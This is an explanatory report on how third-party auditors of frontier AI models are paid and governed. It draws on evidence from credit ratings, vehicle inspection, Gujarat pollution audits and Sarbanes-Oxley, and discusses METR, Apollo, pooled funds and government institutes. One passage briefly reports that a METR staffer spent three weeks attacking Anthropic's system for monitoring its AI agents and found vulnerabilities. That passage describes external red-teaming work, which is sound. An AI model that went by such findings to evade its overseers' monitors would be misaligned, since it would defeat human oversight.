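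Defaults do not seem to have been harder to predict in the industries where Fitch did well, since ordinary accounting figures predicted them just as well there. Rating shopping is also an unlikely cause, because Moody's and S&P rate almost every bond anyway. Becker and Milbourn think reputation is the better explanation. An agency that expects less future business has less to gain from protecting its good name. In DeAngelo's terms, competition can increase what an auditor gives up by being honest and also reduce what it loses if someone catches it being lenient.

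Other economists dispute the result. They controlled for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. Becker and Milbourn also mention a study in which the arrival of a second agency made ratings of insurance companies more informative.

Vehicle inspection is a simpler case, because most drivers want only to pass. New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages cannot compete by charging less. The fee is also small compared with the repair work a loyal customer brings in over the years. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

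A study examined 28 million car tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Each extra competitor within 0.2 miles of a facility raised a car's chance of passing there by 0.07 percentage points, from an average of 93%. That amounts to passing one more of every hundred cars that should fail.

Three further comparisons point to cheating. Competitors had no such effect on police departments, universities and other organisations that tested only their own vehicles, and so had no customers to lose. The effect was concentrated in cars built before 2001, on which a mechanic can more easily erase the stored fault codes before the test without being caught. New garages, which still had to win customers, responded more strongly to nearby rivals than established ones did.

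An effect of one car in a hundred would hardly justify redesigning an inspection system, but Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, found a much larger one in Chile. The Chilean government decides how many firms may inspect cars in each local market. The study covered over 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old in more than 50 markets, about half of which had only one firm. When a new competitor arrived, the share of cars passing at existing stations rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The pass rate for emissions alone rose by about 5 points from 90%, so the stations rejected about half as many polluting cars as before. Air pollution rose by about 20% in places where a competitor entered.

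Pass rates began to rise at least two quarters before the new station opened. Barahona and colleagues suggest that existing stations were building a reputation for easy passes to keep their customers. Concern for reputation, often the main defence of client-paid auditing, seems to have encouraged leniency here because the customers who chose the inspector did not bear most of the harm from a false pass.

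Most of the damage came from the first competitor, and later ones added little. This could explain the small effect in New York, where most garages already had plenty of competition. It is also discouraging for AI, because limiting the number of approved auditors would not solve the problem unless only one were approved. However, a single auditor could become slow, expensive or too close to the government. Inspecting cars is also a much more standard task than auditing a frontier model. After a competitor arrived, Chilean stations also spent about 26% less time on each inspection, which might mean better service or less careful work.

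Unlike an experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat, none of these studies assigned auditors or their pay at random. Studies of credit ratings reach different conclusions about whether competition does harm. But both studies of vehicle inspection found that competition made inspectors more lenient, and the Chilean evidence is especially strong because it covers the same cars and firms before and after a new competitor arrived.

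### OpenAI and FrontierMath

AI evaluation has also had a dispute over who pays, though it involved a test of ability rather than a safety certificate. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced its model o3 and said it had scored just over 25%.

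On the same day, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper on the benchmark. Until then, the public had not known that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. Epoch had told only some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems that an AI company was paying, and had not named the company. In January 2025, after a contractor complained online, the public learned that OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

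Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, said the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the funding or the access until around o3's launch. He admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness. OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. Later that month Epoch published more detailed terms, which showed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch would withhold the solutions to a set of 50 to check OpenAI's results independently.

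Epoch ran its own test of the public version of o3 in April 2025 and reported a score of about 10%. OpenAI's earlier figure could still have been accurate, because its December test used a different version of the model and a different selection of problems, and may have used more computing power.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems or that Epoch biased a result in OpenAI's favour. Epoch's published score was embarrassing for OpenAI, its funder. But for several weeks people read OpenAI's score as a result on an independent test, without knowing that OpenAI had paid for the test and held most of the answers. Earlier disclosure would have let readers judge the arrangement, but OpenAI would still have had access to those answers, so Epoch would still have needed the withheld set.

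### When reputation works

Client-paid auditors often resist their clients. Francis, Mehta and Zhao (2015) cite two studies in which accountants reported more conservatively on clients that were large relative to the local office handling the audit. If fear of losing fees were the strongest influence, they should have treated these clients most gently. A plausible reason is that a large client's collapse would harm the auditor most. Larger offices were also more likely to warn that a client might not survive, as expected under DeAngelo's account.

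Rating agencies have a better record than their critics sometimes suggest. Becker and Milbourn point to strong evidence that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P from 1997 to 2002. At that time, Fitch was only beginning to gain ground in many industries. The two older agencies had a valuable position to protect, and issuers had few alternatives.

Another favourable example is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which has tested electrical products since the 1890s and now charges manufacturers for the tests. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who is generally critical of client-paid certification, accepts in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that it works for UL. The people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might burn, so they prefer one with a trustworthy mark, and manufacturers pay for serious tests to satisfy them. But much of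 the danger from frontier AI falls on people who neither bought the system nor agreed to its use.

Reputation alone is a less reliable safeguard when the harm would fall on people other than the customer. A hospital that buys an AI tool for reading scans may well insist on a strict auditor, because it will have to answer for mistakes with its own patients, but it has little reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to help someone attack a stranger's computers. Developer-paid certification might therefore work fairly well for ordinary product quality but fail for the severe risks that most concern AI safety researchers.

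### Weil's objection and the licensing reply

Most American proposals for independent verification organizations (IVOs) would let developers choose and pay their verifier. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire a licensed IVO. Connecticut has enacted a pilot programme that may approve up to five IVOs. Supporters expect competition among IVOs to produce better technical standards than a government agency could write, and to keep those standards current.

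On 29 July Weil argued that this competition would instead push IVOs towards leniency. An IVO that relies on repeat business from the developers it clears has a reason to be lenient, and a developer comparing several IVOs will find the most lenient one. Weil compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The problem gets worse if a certificate also protects the developer from lawsuits, as a failed California bill, SB 813, would have allowed. Ordinary liability gives a developer a reason to reduce any risk it can address inexpensively, but a developer shielded from liability only has to do enough to earn the certificate.

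Fathom, which backed the California bill, has turned the IVO idea into model legislation. According to Weil, supporters of IVOs reply that the government would license the verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that graded too easily. In the earlier example, revocation would raise the penalty for leniency well above 20 million, because an IVO that lost its licence would lose every client at once.

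Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* acknowledges that many AI evaluators have commercial relationships with companies whose systems they might assess, and that the field has no agreed definition of independence. It calls for codes of conduct and accreditation. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN, whom Fathom interviewed, expects that people will always suspect bias in a "pay-for-play business" and wants accreditors to make sure all auditors follow the same rules.

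Weil answers that revocation brings back the problem IVOs were meant to solve. To know that a verifier has been too lenient, officials must be able to second-guess its technical judgement and withstand pressure from powerful companies. Supporters want private verifiers largely because they think the government lacks that expertise. Weil argues that if the government could reliably build a body that could do this, there would be much less reason to outsource the work.

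An overseer would need some expertise to check auditors' work, but much less than it would need to write every standard and examine every model. Checking a sample of audits takes fewer experts than carrying out all of them. The overseer could also give auditors a system with flaws it already knows about and see which ones find them.

Bennett and colleagues found that competition made New York's vehicle inspection garages more lenient, even though the state audited them. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, at least one for each facility. These audits and customers' complaints led it to revoke 66 licences and suspend another 109. Chile also supervised its stations intensively, but Barahona and colleagues doubt that it could credibly threaten anything worse than ending a firm's right to operate.

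Revocation might be an even less believable threat in AI. New York can lose 66 garages without inconveniencing many drivers. A state with five approved verifiers, perhaps only two of them able to assess the most advanced models, would hesitate to close one because developers would need to find a replacement and releases could stall in the meantime.

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) studies a similar problem with a mathematical model of 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Auditors choose whether to invest in good methods, which cost more than clients will pay, and the government cannot directly tell good auditors from bad. In the model, paying auditors mainly for catching unsafe behaviour works badly because good auditors deter it, so they soon have little left to catch and lose their reward for staying good. The paper recommends rewarding auditors by default and withholding the money when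 the government finds that they missed something they should have caught.

In this model, private auditors balanced safety against unnecessary delay better than direct government regulation did. That supports Fathom's side, although the game matches companies with auditors, so it leaves out companies shopping for a lenient one. The recommended payments also work only if the government remains well able to monitor the AI market. So even a scheme built around private auditors would need public experts who could recognise a bad audit, as Weil argues. Weil would rather have insurers do the verifying, who would have to pay for some of their mistakes.

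## Who else could pay the auditor?

Since 1996, a court order has required some of the more polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat to submit a yearly environmental audit, and each factory hires and pays its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 plants around the state's two largest cities, in which researchers changed who paid a group of auditors and measured the effect on their reports.

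The existing system had some safeguards. An audit firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the state's pollution regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Auditors paid so little were probably often skipping measurements.

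The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of 233 plants, which had to accept the assignment. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges, who never audited these plants, made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average was still 45,000.

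The other 240 plants kept the old system, and the researchers had readings repeated at some of them too. Auditors there reported that 93% of readings for suspended particles, an air pollutant, were within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant. Under the new system, that figure was 23 percentage points lower, or about 80% less. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement was not merely due to more honest firms joining the scheme.

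The factories also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The largest cuts came at the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of penalties from the regulator.

### From factories to frontier models

Every plant in the treatment group received the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing the payer. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business. The higher fee probably achieved little by itself, because doing the work properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs and the new fee was only 21,000 above the old average.

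The repeat measurements would be the hardest part to copy in AI. Gujarat limits suspended particles to 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second team can check a reading by putting a probe in the same chimney. AI safeguards have no such limit, so two competent teams might honestly disagree. Auditors paid for agreeing with the second team might then learn to predict its opinion instead of forming their own. Repeat checks would work better for narrower tasks, such as rerunning a cyber test or counting how many planted flaws an auditor finds.

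Random assignment also works best in a large market. Between 34 and 42 audit firms took part in the Gujarat study each year, but only a handful of organisations can assess the most capable AI models. An evaluator that expects to evaluate the same few developers every year may still want to stay on good terms with them, even if they don't pay it.

Gujarat also had a regulator that acted on bad findings. In the year before the study, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once. An honest audit of an AI model might change much less if nobody could act on it.

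### Pooling the developers' money

The closest AI proposal to the Gujarat scheme is a common fund that developers pay into and that hires the assessors. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) set out a version in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. Each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, so contributions would rise with spending. A company spending $19 billion to $100 billion would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to what large American companies pay for financial audits.

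The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and an independent non-profit would run it with advice from industry and civil society. The fund would also approve assessment methods and set entry requirements for assessors, such as good internal security and a record of testing models for weaknesses. Assessors would rotate between developers after a set period. They would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

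Gujarat's experience suggests that some of these safeguards matter more than others. Its old audit system required plants to rotate auditors but still produced false reports, because a plant could replace one lenient auditor with another. Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer is therefore a more promising part of the plan than rotation. The plan has no equivalent of Gujarat's repeat measurements, though it recommends that a second person check important work.

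Under this plan, no developer could dismiss its own auditor. But if membership were voluntary, a developer could stop contributing after a bad report, and several developers acting together could leave the fund short of money. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to recruit the founding members and provide the initial money, which would give developers early influence over the rules. A developer with a seat on the fund's board might also welcome a harsh report on a competitor.

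Anthropic (2026) discussed pooled funding in its *Advanced AI Framework*, a legislative proposal published in June. Large developers would have to engage at least one qualified evaluator regularly, starting within six months of enactment. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the company's most capable models, and state in a published review whether it agreed with the company's assessment of each major risk. Evaluators would have to certify their independence, which might include disclosing their funding, shareholdings, board seats and past employment.

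The framework suggests paying evaluators with government money or from a common industry fund. To discourage "evaluator shopping", it also suggests that agencies rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and that highly rated ones could be assigned to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high. These measures are optional. The firm requirement is only to engage an evaluator, so a legislature could adopt it and still let developers choose and pay their own. Rating evaluators by their published reasoning is also a weaker check than repeating their tests, since a well-argued review can miss a serious flaw.

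OpenAI's proposal stays closer to the client-pays model. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* calls it the weakest on this point of three plans from the spring of 2026, because developers would hire their own auditors without licensing or rules on financial independence. Fathom campaigns for the licensed alternative, but its description of the difference is fair.

In September, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as the first evaluator to work inside the company, and agreed to pay for the work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither existed yet. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's investment would average at least $200 million a year, or at least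 four times the largest contribution in Koivula and Tlaie's plan. If close evaluation of a frontier developer costs that much, a company spending $100 billion would have to contribute 0.2% of its spending instead of 0.05%.

### Donors instead of clients

METR pays for its work mainly with donations. Its current policy bars gifts that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct, and it has not accepted funding from the companies themselves. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and UK AISI. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European Union's AI Office.

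This policy is stricter than it used to be. In an earlier fundraising post, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She also wrote that METR needed money to compete with developers for people who can follow the developers' increasingly complex safety arguments, and that the developers' rapidly rising pay limited how many it could afford to hire.

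METR still accepts one valuable thing from developers, "significant free tokens". Tokens are the small pieces of text by which developers measure and charge for model use. METR uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so a developer would raise METR's costs if it stopped providing them. Donors could pay for the use of public models, but only the developer can provide access to a model it has not released.

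METR has nevertheless published findings that developers would not welcome. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not cut METR off, and in October it began giving a METR team access similar to its employees', according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). This one example can't show how a developer would respond to a report that threatened a major release.

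Money seems to be less of a problem than it was. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. A year earlier, Koivula and Tlaie had called philanthropy unpredictable and insufficient. Their claim that it is insufficient now looks weaker for METR, but one organisation's success doesn't secure funding for the whole field, and donors can change their priorities.

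Donors who pay for audits may themselves have invested in AI companies. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces links among AI companies, charities associated with effective altruism and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of research organisations that includes METR. In the pattern Bak-Coleman describes, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move between all of them. People might distrust these evaluators for the same reason they might distrust an environmental inspector funded by a charity whose donors had invested in BP and Shell.

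Bak-Coleman applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust an assessment materially less. Many probably would. A donor who owns shares in a developer gains when its models succeed, and giving the shares to a foundation only partly solves the problem, because the foundation has more to spend when the shares rise. However, these financial links do not show that any evaluator softened a verdict, and several of METR's large funders are general-purpose foundations.

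Donations can also bias an evaluator in the opposite direction, toward finding danger. Donors who fear an AI catastrophe may be more interested in alarming results than reassuring ones, and an evaluator that keeps finding little danger could struggle to raise funds. A broad mix of donors would help with both problems.

Changing who pays an auditor would not remove any social ties its staff have to AI companies. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, partly because METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

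### Customers and investors

Investors have a reason to pay for accurate information before they buy shares, and so do customers before they rely on a product. As a small example, Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists a 2025 payment from the investment firm Sequoia Capital Global Equities for research on trends in reinforcement learning, a method of training AI by rewarding good results. That research was about the industry, though, and did not assess whether a particular company's model was safe.

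The main obstacle is that people can use a published audit without paying for it. Suppose a thorough audit costs $20 million, and 1,000 business customers would each gain $50,000 from reading it. Together they would gain $50 million, so the audit is worth buying. But no customer would pay for it alone, and each would prefer to let the others pay. Keeping the report private would make it easier to charge for, but would hide it from everyone else the model might harm. Rating agencies faced the same problem before they began charging issuers.

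Large buyers such as cloud companies and banks have enough purchasing power to make an audit a condition of their contracts. But they would mostly pay to check the risks they face themselves. A bank wants to know whether a model will leak its clients' data, and has less reason to pay to find out whether the same model could help someone design a biological weapon.

Before buying shares, an investor wants to know about every flaw. Afterwards, a public report of a serious flaw could reduce the value of the investment. A fund that pays for audits of companies it already owns may therefore want to be told about flaws privately and have only the good results published.

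### A fixed fee and a cap

A more modest reform would keep the developer as the client but limit its power over the auditor. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes rules an evaluator can adopt on its own. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, generally asks its clients to pay a fair market price. It refuses any fee that depends on the result, and it won't take separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a developer do not work on that developer's evaluation.

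Apollo takes the opposite position from METR and has a reasonable argument for it. Evaluators who work for free depend on donors and may never build a lasting profession. Apollo presents payment by clients as suitable until the field is ready for something better. Its rules prevent a developer from openly buying a particular result, but not from hiring another evaluator next time if it is dissatisfied.

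Fixing the fee would not stop that either. New York's garages could not compete on price, but they still competed on leniency.

A cap on the share of an auditor's fees that comes from any one client would make losing a client less damaging. International ethics rules for accountants require extra safeguards when one listed client supplies more than 15% of a firm's fees for two years running. An auditor whose clients all paid the same fees would need at least seven to stay below 15%. If it worked only for five frontier developers, it would earn 20% from each. A strict cap would therefore exclude such specialists unless they found other work.

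A cap on the share of an auditor's income that comes from any one AI developer would favour large, diversified firms like Accenture, which would survive the loss of any developer's fees. But such firms often have other business with the companies they assess. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it needs a good relationship with Anthropic even if audit fees are a small part of its income. A cap that counted only those fees would not limit this kind of dependence.

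### Is the state a neutral payer?

Taxpayer funding appears to solve many of these problems, because UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do not lose a client when they criticise a model. Anthropic suggests in its framework that a government evaluator could eventually supplement or replace private ones.

A public institute's funding depends on politics. Britain gave UK AISI's predecessor an initial £100 million in 2023. In 2024 the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute that became CAISI, about a seventh of what METR later raised in six months. A public institute also has to hire from the same pool of highly paid experts as METR, often under government pay rules. Developers can lobby politicians to cut its budget, though they can't cut it themselves.

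Both institutes also belong to departments that promote the AI industry. UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which gave the institute its present name in February 2025 and, on the same day, announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. CAISI is part of the Department of Commerce, which in June 2025 also gave it the job of defending American AI companies against burdensome foreign regulation. An official who wants to attract investment, or whose department already relies on a model, has a reason to hope for a good result, though neither arrangement proves that any test was biased.

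A government can also be in open conflict with a developer. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes the court cases in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a divided appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

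CAISI did not make that designation, so the dispute is not evidence that its assessments are unfair. But CAISI and the Pentagon answer to the same president. If CAISI had reported a serious flaw in Claude during the dispute, many people would have suspected that the report was punishment. The Pentagon also wanted fewer restrictions on how it could use the model, an unusual position for a government that might be asked to judge whether a model's restrictions are strong enough.

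A foreign institute may have fewer of these conflicts. UK AISI has less reason than an American agency to protect an American developer or to punish it for a quarrel with Washington. But it has less power to demand access, and the British government wants American AI companies to invest in Britain.

Governments can partly protect a public assessor by giving it a multi-year budget and placing it outside the departments that buy or promote AI. They can also charge developers for its work. American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their medicines since 1992, and a company can't choose another reviewer if it dislikes the decision. The regulator still negotiates the fee programme with the industry every five years, including targets for how quickly it reviews new drugs, so the companies keep some influence as a group.

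The table compares the five ways of paying the auditor. Insurers could also pay, and their main advantage is that they would lose money after a bad judgement.

| Payer | Who can punish an unwelcome verdict? | Is the money enough for frontier work? | New conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy on developers, with assigned auditors | The fund's managers, or developers as a group if they can stop contributing | Probably, if the rate is high enough | The industry may influence the fund, and rivals may want harsh reports on each other |
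| Donors | Donors, or the developer by ending free tokens and access | For a few organisations, while donors stay interested | Donors may own AI shares or have strong views about AI risk |
| Taxpayers | Ministers and legislators | Depends on the country and its government | The state also buys AI, promotes the industry and has disputes with developers |
| Customers or investors | The buyers of the audit, or the developer by refusing access | Unlikely for public audits, because others can read them for free | Customers may ignore harm to others, and investors may want bad news kept private |
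| The developer, with a fixed fee and a cap | The developer, by choosing another auditor | Yes, if the fee covers a thorough audit | The cap favours large firms that may have other business with the developer |

Of these, a compulsory levy with assigned auditors has the best evidence, because it most resembles what worked in Gujarat. The arrangement would be stronger if a public institute used tax money to repeat a sample of the auditors' tests, and if donors funded research that neither the industry nor the government had requested. A developer that disliked a finding would then have to influence several payers with different interests. This protection would be weaker during an investment boom, when the developers, their shareholders and the ministry of industry might all want the same model released.

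## How should the auditor and its client be governed?

In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million to audit its accounts and another $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen earned more than $8 billion worldwide, so Enron supplied well under 1% of its income. A cap on the share of an auditor's income that can come from any one client would not have exposed the problem.

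Inside Andersen, the dependence was much greater. David Duncan, the partner in charge of the audit, had built his career on Enron. In February 2001 senior Andersen accountants discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They also discussed the money that Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, was making from partnerships that did business with the company. According to Fox News (2015), they estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year and decided they could manage the risks. Soon afterwards Enron complained about Carl Bass, an in-house expert at Andersen who had objected to some of Enron's accounting, and Andersen took him off Enron matters.

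Andersen approved accounts that overstated Enron's earnings by $586 million over nearly five years, and later admitted shredding documents, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Andersen's Reputation in Shreds*. Enron's board had a committee of outside directors to oversee the audit, but one of them received $6,000 a month from Enron for consulting, and another ran a cancer centre that Enron had donated to.

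### The rules that followed

Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, *Public Law 107–204* (2002). It bans auditors from selling certain services to the companies they audit, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal auditing and the design of financial computer systems. Other services, such as tax advice, need advance approval from the client's audit committee. The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must step down after five years, though their firm can stay. A firm also can't audit a company if the company's chief executive or a top finance officer worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year.

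The Act also made the auditor answer to a committee of independent directors instead of the company's managers. The committee must hire, pay and oversee the auditor and settle its disagreements with management. Committee members can't accept consulting fees from the company, and the company has to provide whatever audit budget the committee sets. Executives may not coerce or mislead an auditor. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, inspects their work and can punish them.

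Some of these rules would have changed little at Enron. Its chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, had also come from Andersen, but about a decade earlier, so a one-year cooling-off period would not have affected him. The ban on consulting fees would have applied to the first of the two directors but probably not to the second, because the money went to his institution rather than to him.

### Which rules improved audits?

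Audits seem to have improved after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. In *SOX After Ten Years* (2014), Coates and Srinivasan reviewed the research and cited a study in which auditors' share of detected frauds rose from 6% to 24%. Companies also did less to inflate their reported profits through accounting estimates, although some turned to other methods, such as cutting discretionary spending. But the Act applied to almost every large listed company at once, just as investors and stock exchanges were becoming stricter, so researchers had no good comparison group and no easy way to separate the effects of one rule from those of another.

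The clearest causal evidence concerns Section 404, a rule that has little to do with independence. It requires companies to report on their internal controls and auditors to check those reports. Smaller companies were exempt, so researchers could compare companies just above and just below the size threshold. Those above it reported their profits more cautiously, but their audit fees rose by 86%.

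Studies support some of the independence rules more than others. William Kinney, Zoe-Vonna Palmrose and Susan Scholz found in 2004 that companies that bought internal auditing or financial computer systems from their auditor were not clearly more likely to have to correct their accounts. Those that bought tax services had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditor learned more about the business. The evidence for partner rotation is stronger. In China, auditors demanded more corrections in a departing partner's last year and a new partner's first year, which suggests that partners are more careful when a colleague is about to see their work.

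The evidence for independent committees and outside inspection is more encouraging. Joseph Carcello and Terry Neal (2003) found that, among companies whose auditors had warned that the company might not survive, those with more independent audit committees were less likely to dismiss the auditor afterwards. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compared auditors that the PCAOB could inspect with auditors it could not, because some foreign governments blocked its inspections. The auditors open to inspection issued more warnings about clients' survival and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Neither study assigned companies or auditors at random, but both measured what auditors and clients did after bad news.

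Sarbanes-Oxley also had a perverse effect. Fewer than a third of the companies that made serious corrections to their accounts had previously reported a weakness in their controls. Coates and Srinivasan cite evidence that the companies that had not reported one were less likely to face lawsuits, official penalties or a change of managers and auditors than those that had, possibly because their managers could more plausibly claim ignorance. An AI law could have the same effect if a developer that recorded an auditor's warning faced more trouble after an accident than a developer that had avoided hearing one.

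### The overseer in 2026

The PCAOB shows how hard it is to protect an overseer from the government that appoints it. The *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* gives it five full-time members with five-year terms. Exactly two must be or have been certified accountants, and none may take money from an audit firm apart from a fixed pension. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the members and approves the board's budget and standards.

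Since a 2010 Supreme Court decision, the SEC has also been able to remove members without giving a reason. Bloomberg Government's *Atkins Treads Familiar Path with Audit Board Leadership Overhaul* describes how SEC chairs of both parties have remade the board. PCAOB chair Erica Williams resigned in July 2025 at the request of SEC chair Paul Atkins. The SEC appointed four new members in January 2026, including a retired partner of the audit firm Ernst & Young (EY) as chair, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins Expects New PCAOB Members to Bring Board Back* (2026).

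The SEC also cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362.1 million, and its chair's pay by 52% (Thomson Reuters, *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending*, 2026). Some politicians saw the new appointments as a departure from the board's duty to protect investors (Parker Poe, *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members*, 2026). In August, Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026) reported that the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

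Atkins, however, presented the cuts as fiscal discipline, the companies that fund the PCAOB had complained about its costs, and the chair's salary of about $323,000 is still high. The PCAOB also remains active. In November 2026 it took away the registration of 97 audit firms, its largest mass revocation (O'Bannon, 2026, *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*). That figure is weak evidence of strictness, since a firm can lose its registration for missing paperwork as well as for bad audits. The same month the PCAOB created five enforcement units, one of them for "super intelligence", the US administration's term for AI (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). Its remit is still the auditing of accounts, so the new unit does not make it a safety regulator for AI models.

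Brundage and colleagues want a similar overseer for AI auditors, with the power to withdraw their credentials. To make it harder for one government to capture, they suggest letting several governments appoint and remove its board members. They also want many of those members to come from outside the AI and auditing industries. Sharing appointments and removals among governments would address what happened to the PCAOB, but the US government is unlikely to give other governments a vote on who oversees the auditors of American AI companies. Fixed terms and removal only for a stated cause would be easier to obtain, though after the 2010 decision an American overseer might have to sit outside the federal government to keep those protections.

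### Few experts, many conflicts

Brundage and colleagues, in a paper led by the auditing non-profit AVERI, adapt most of the rules for financial auditors to AI. The person leading an audit should not directly own shares in the developer, and everyone else on the team should disclose theirs. The audit firm should also limit its reliance on any one client's fees, though they doubt that the usual cap of 10% or 15% would suit frontier AI. They recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between developers and auditors in either direction, and a strict boundary between auditing and consulting.

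These rules make audits harder to staff in AI than in accounting because few people can do the work, and many of them own shares in AI companies. Suppose 200 people could competently lead an audit of a frontier model's safeguards. If 80 own shares in the developer, and another 30 worked there during the past two years, 90 remain. Shares in a competitor are also a problem, since their owner could gain from a harsh report. If 50 of the 90 own such shares, only 40 could lead the audit, and some of those will have better-paid jobs.

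The EU already applies the rule about competitors to notified bodies, the private organisations that assess some high-risk AI systems under its AI Act. In *AI Gatekeepers*, Langenbucher (2026) explains that these bodies must be independent of both the provider and its competitors, and must not offer consultancy that could compromise their judgement. A strict rule about conflicts is easy to meet, however, if the law requires little expertise. New York City's law on AI hiring tools, for example, requires an independent auditor but no licence or other credential.

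People who join an audit firm could sell their shares in the developer, but shares in a private company are hard to sell at short notice. The developer could offer to buy them back, but someone else would have to set the price, because a generous offer could be a favour. Diversified funds are less of a problem because they may hold small stakes in many AI companies, so a single audit would barely affect their value.

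As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues suggest that people who have recently left a developer could work as subcontractors on one narrow technical question while somebody without a conflict of interest leads the audit. They acknowledge that the lead auditor might become a front for a subcontractor who does the real work, and suggest making lead auditors sign their findings. A signature helps if the person signing can understand and challenge the evidence. If only the former employee knows how the developer's training system works, the audit still depends on that person's judgement.

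In AI, auditing is also harder to separate from advice. An auditor clearly shouldn't write a developer's frontier AI framework or build its safeguards and then certify them. But an auditor who breaks through a safeguard will often know how to repair it. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to recommend repairs, which seems sensible as long as the auditor doesn't sell the repair or earn more by finding extra work. The rules also need to cover what an auditor buys from the developer (Accenture, for example, uses Claude Code), because a ban on selling services would not.

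### Who should control the auditor?

At Andersen, the partners who served Enron could overrule the firm's own technical experts. The PCAOB has since written a quality control standard for audit firms, QC 1000, which takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares questions and answers resource on QC 1000*). The version adopted in 2024 requires firms that audit more than 100 listed companies to have at least one outsider review their quality control. This is a modest check on firms whose partners choose their own leaders and share the fees.

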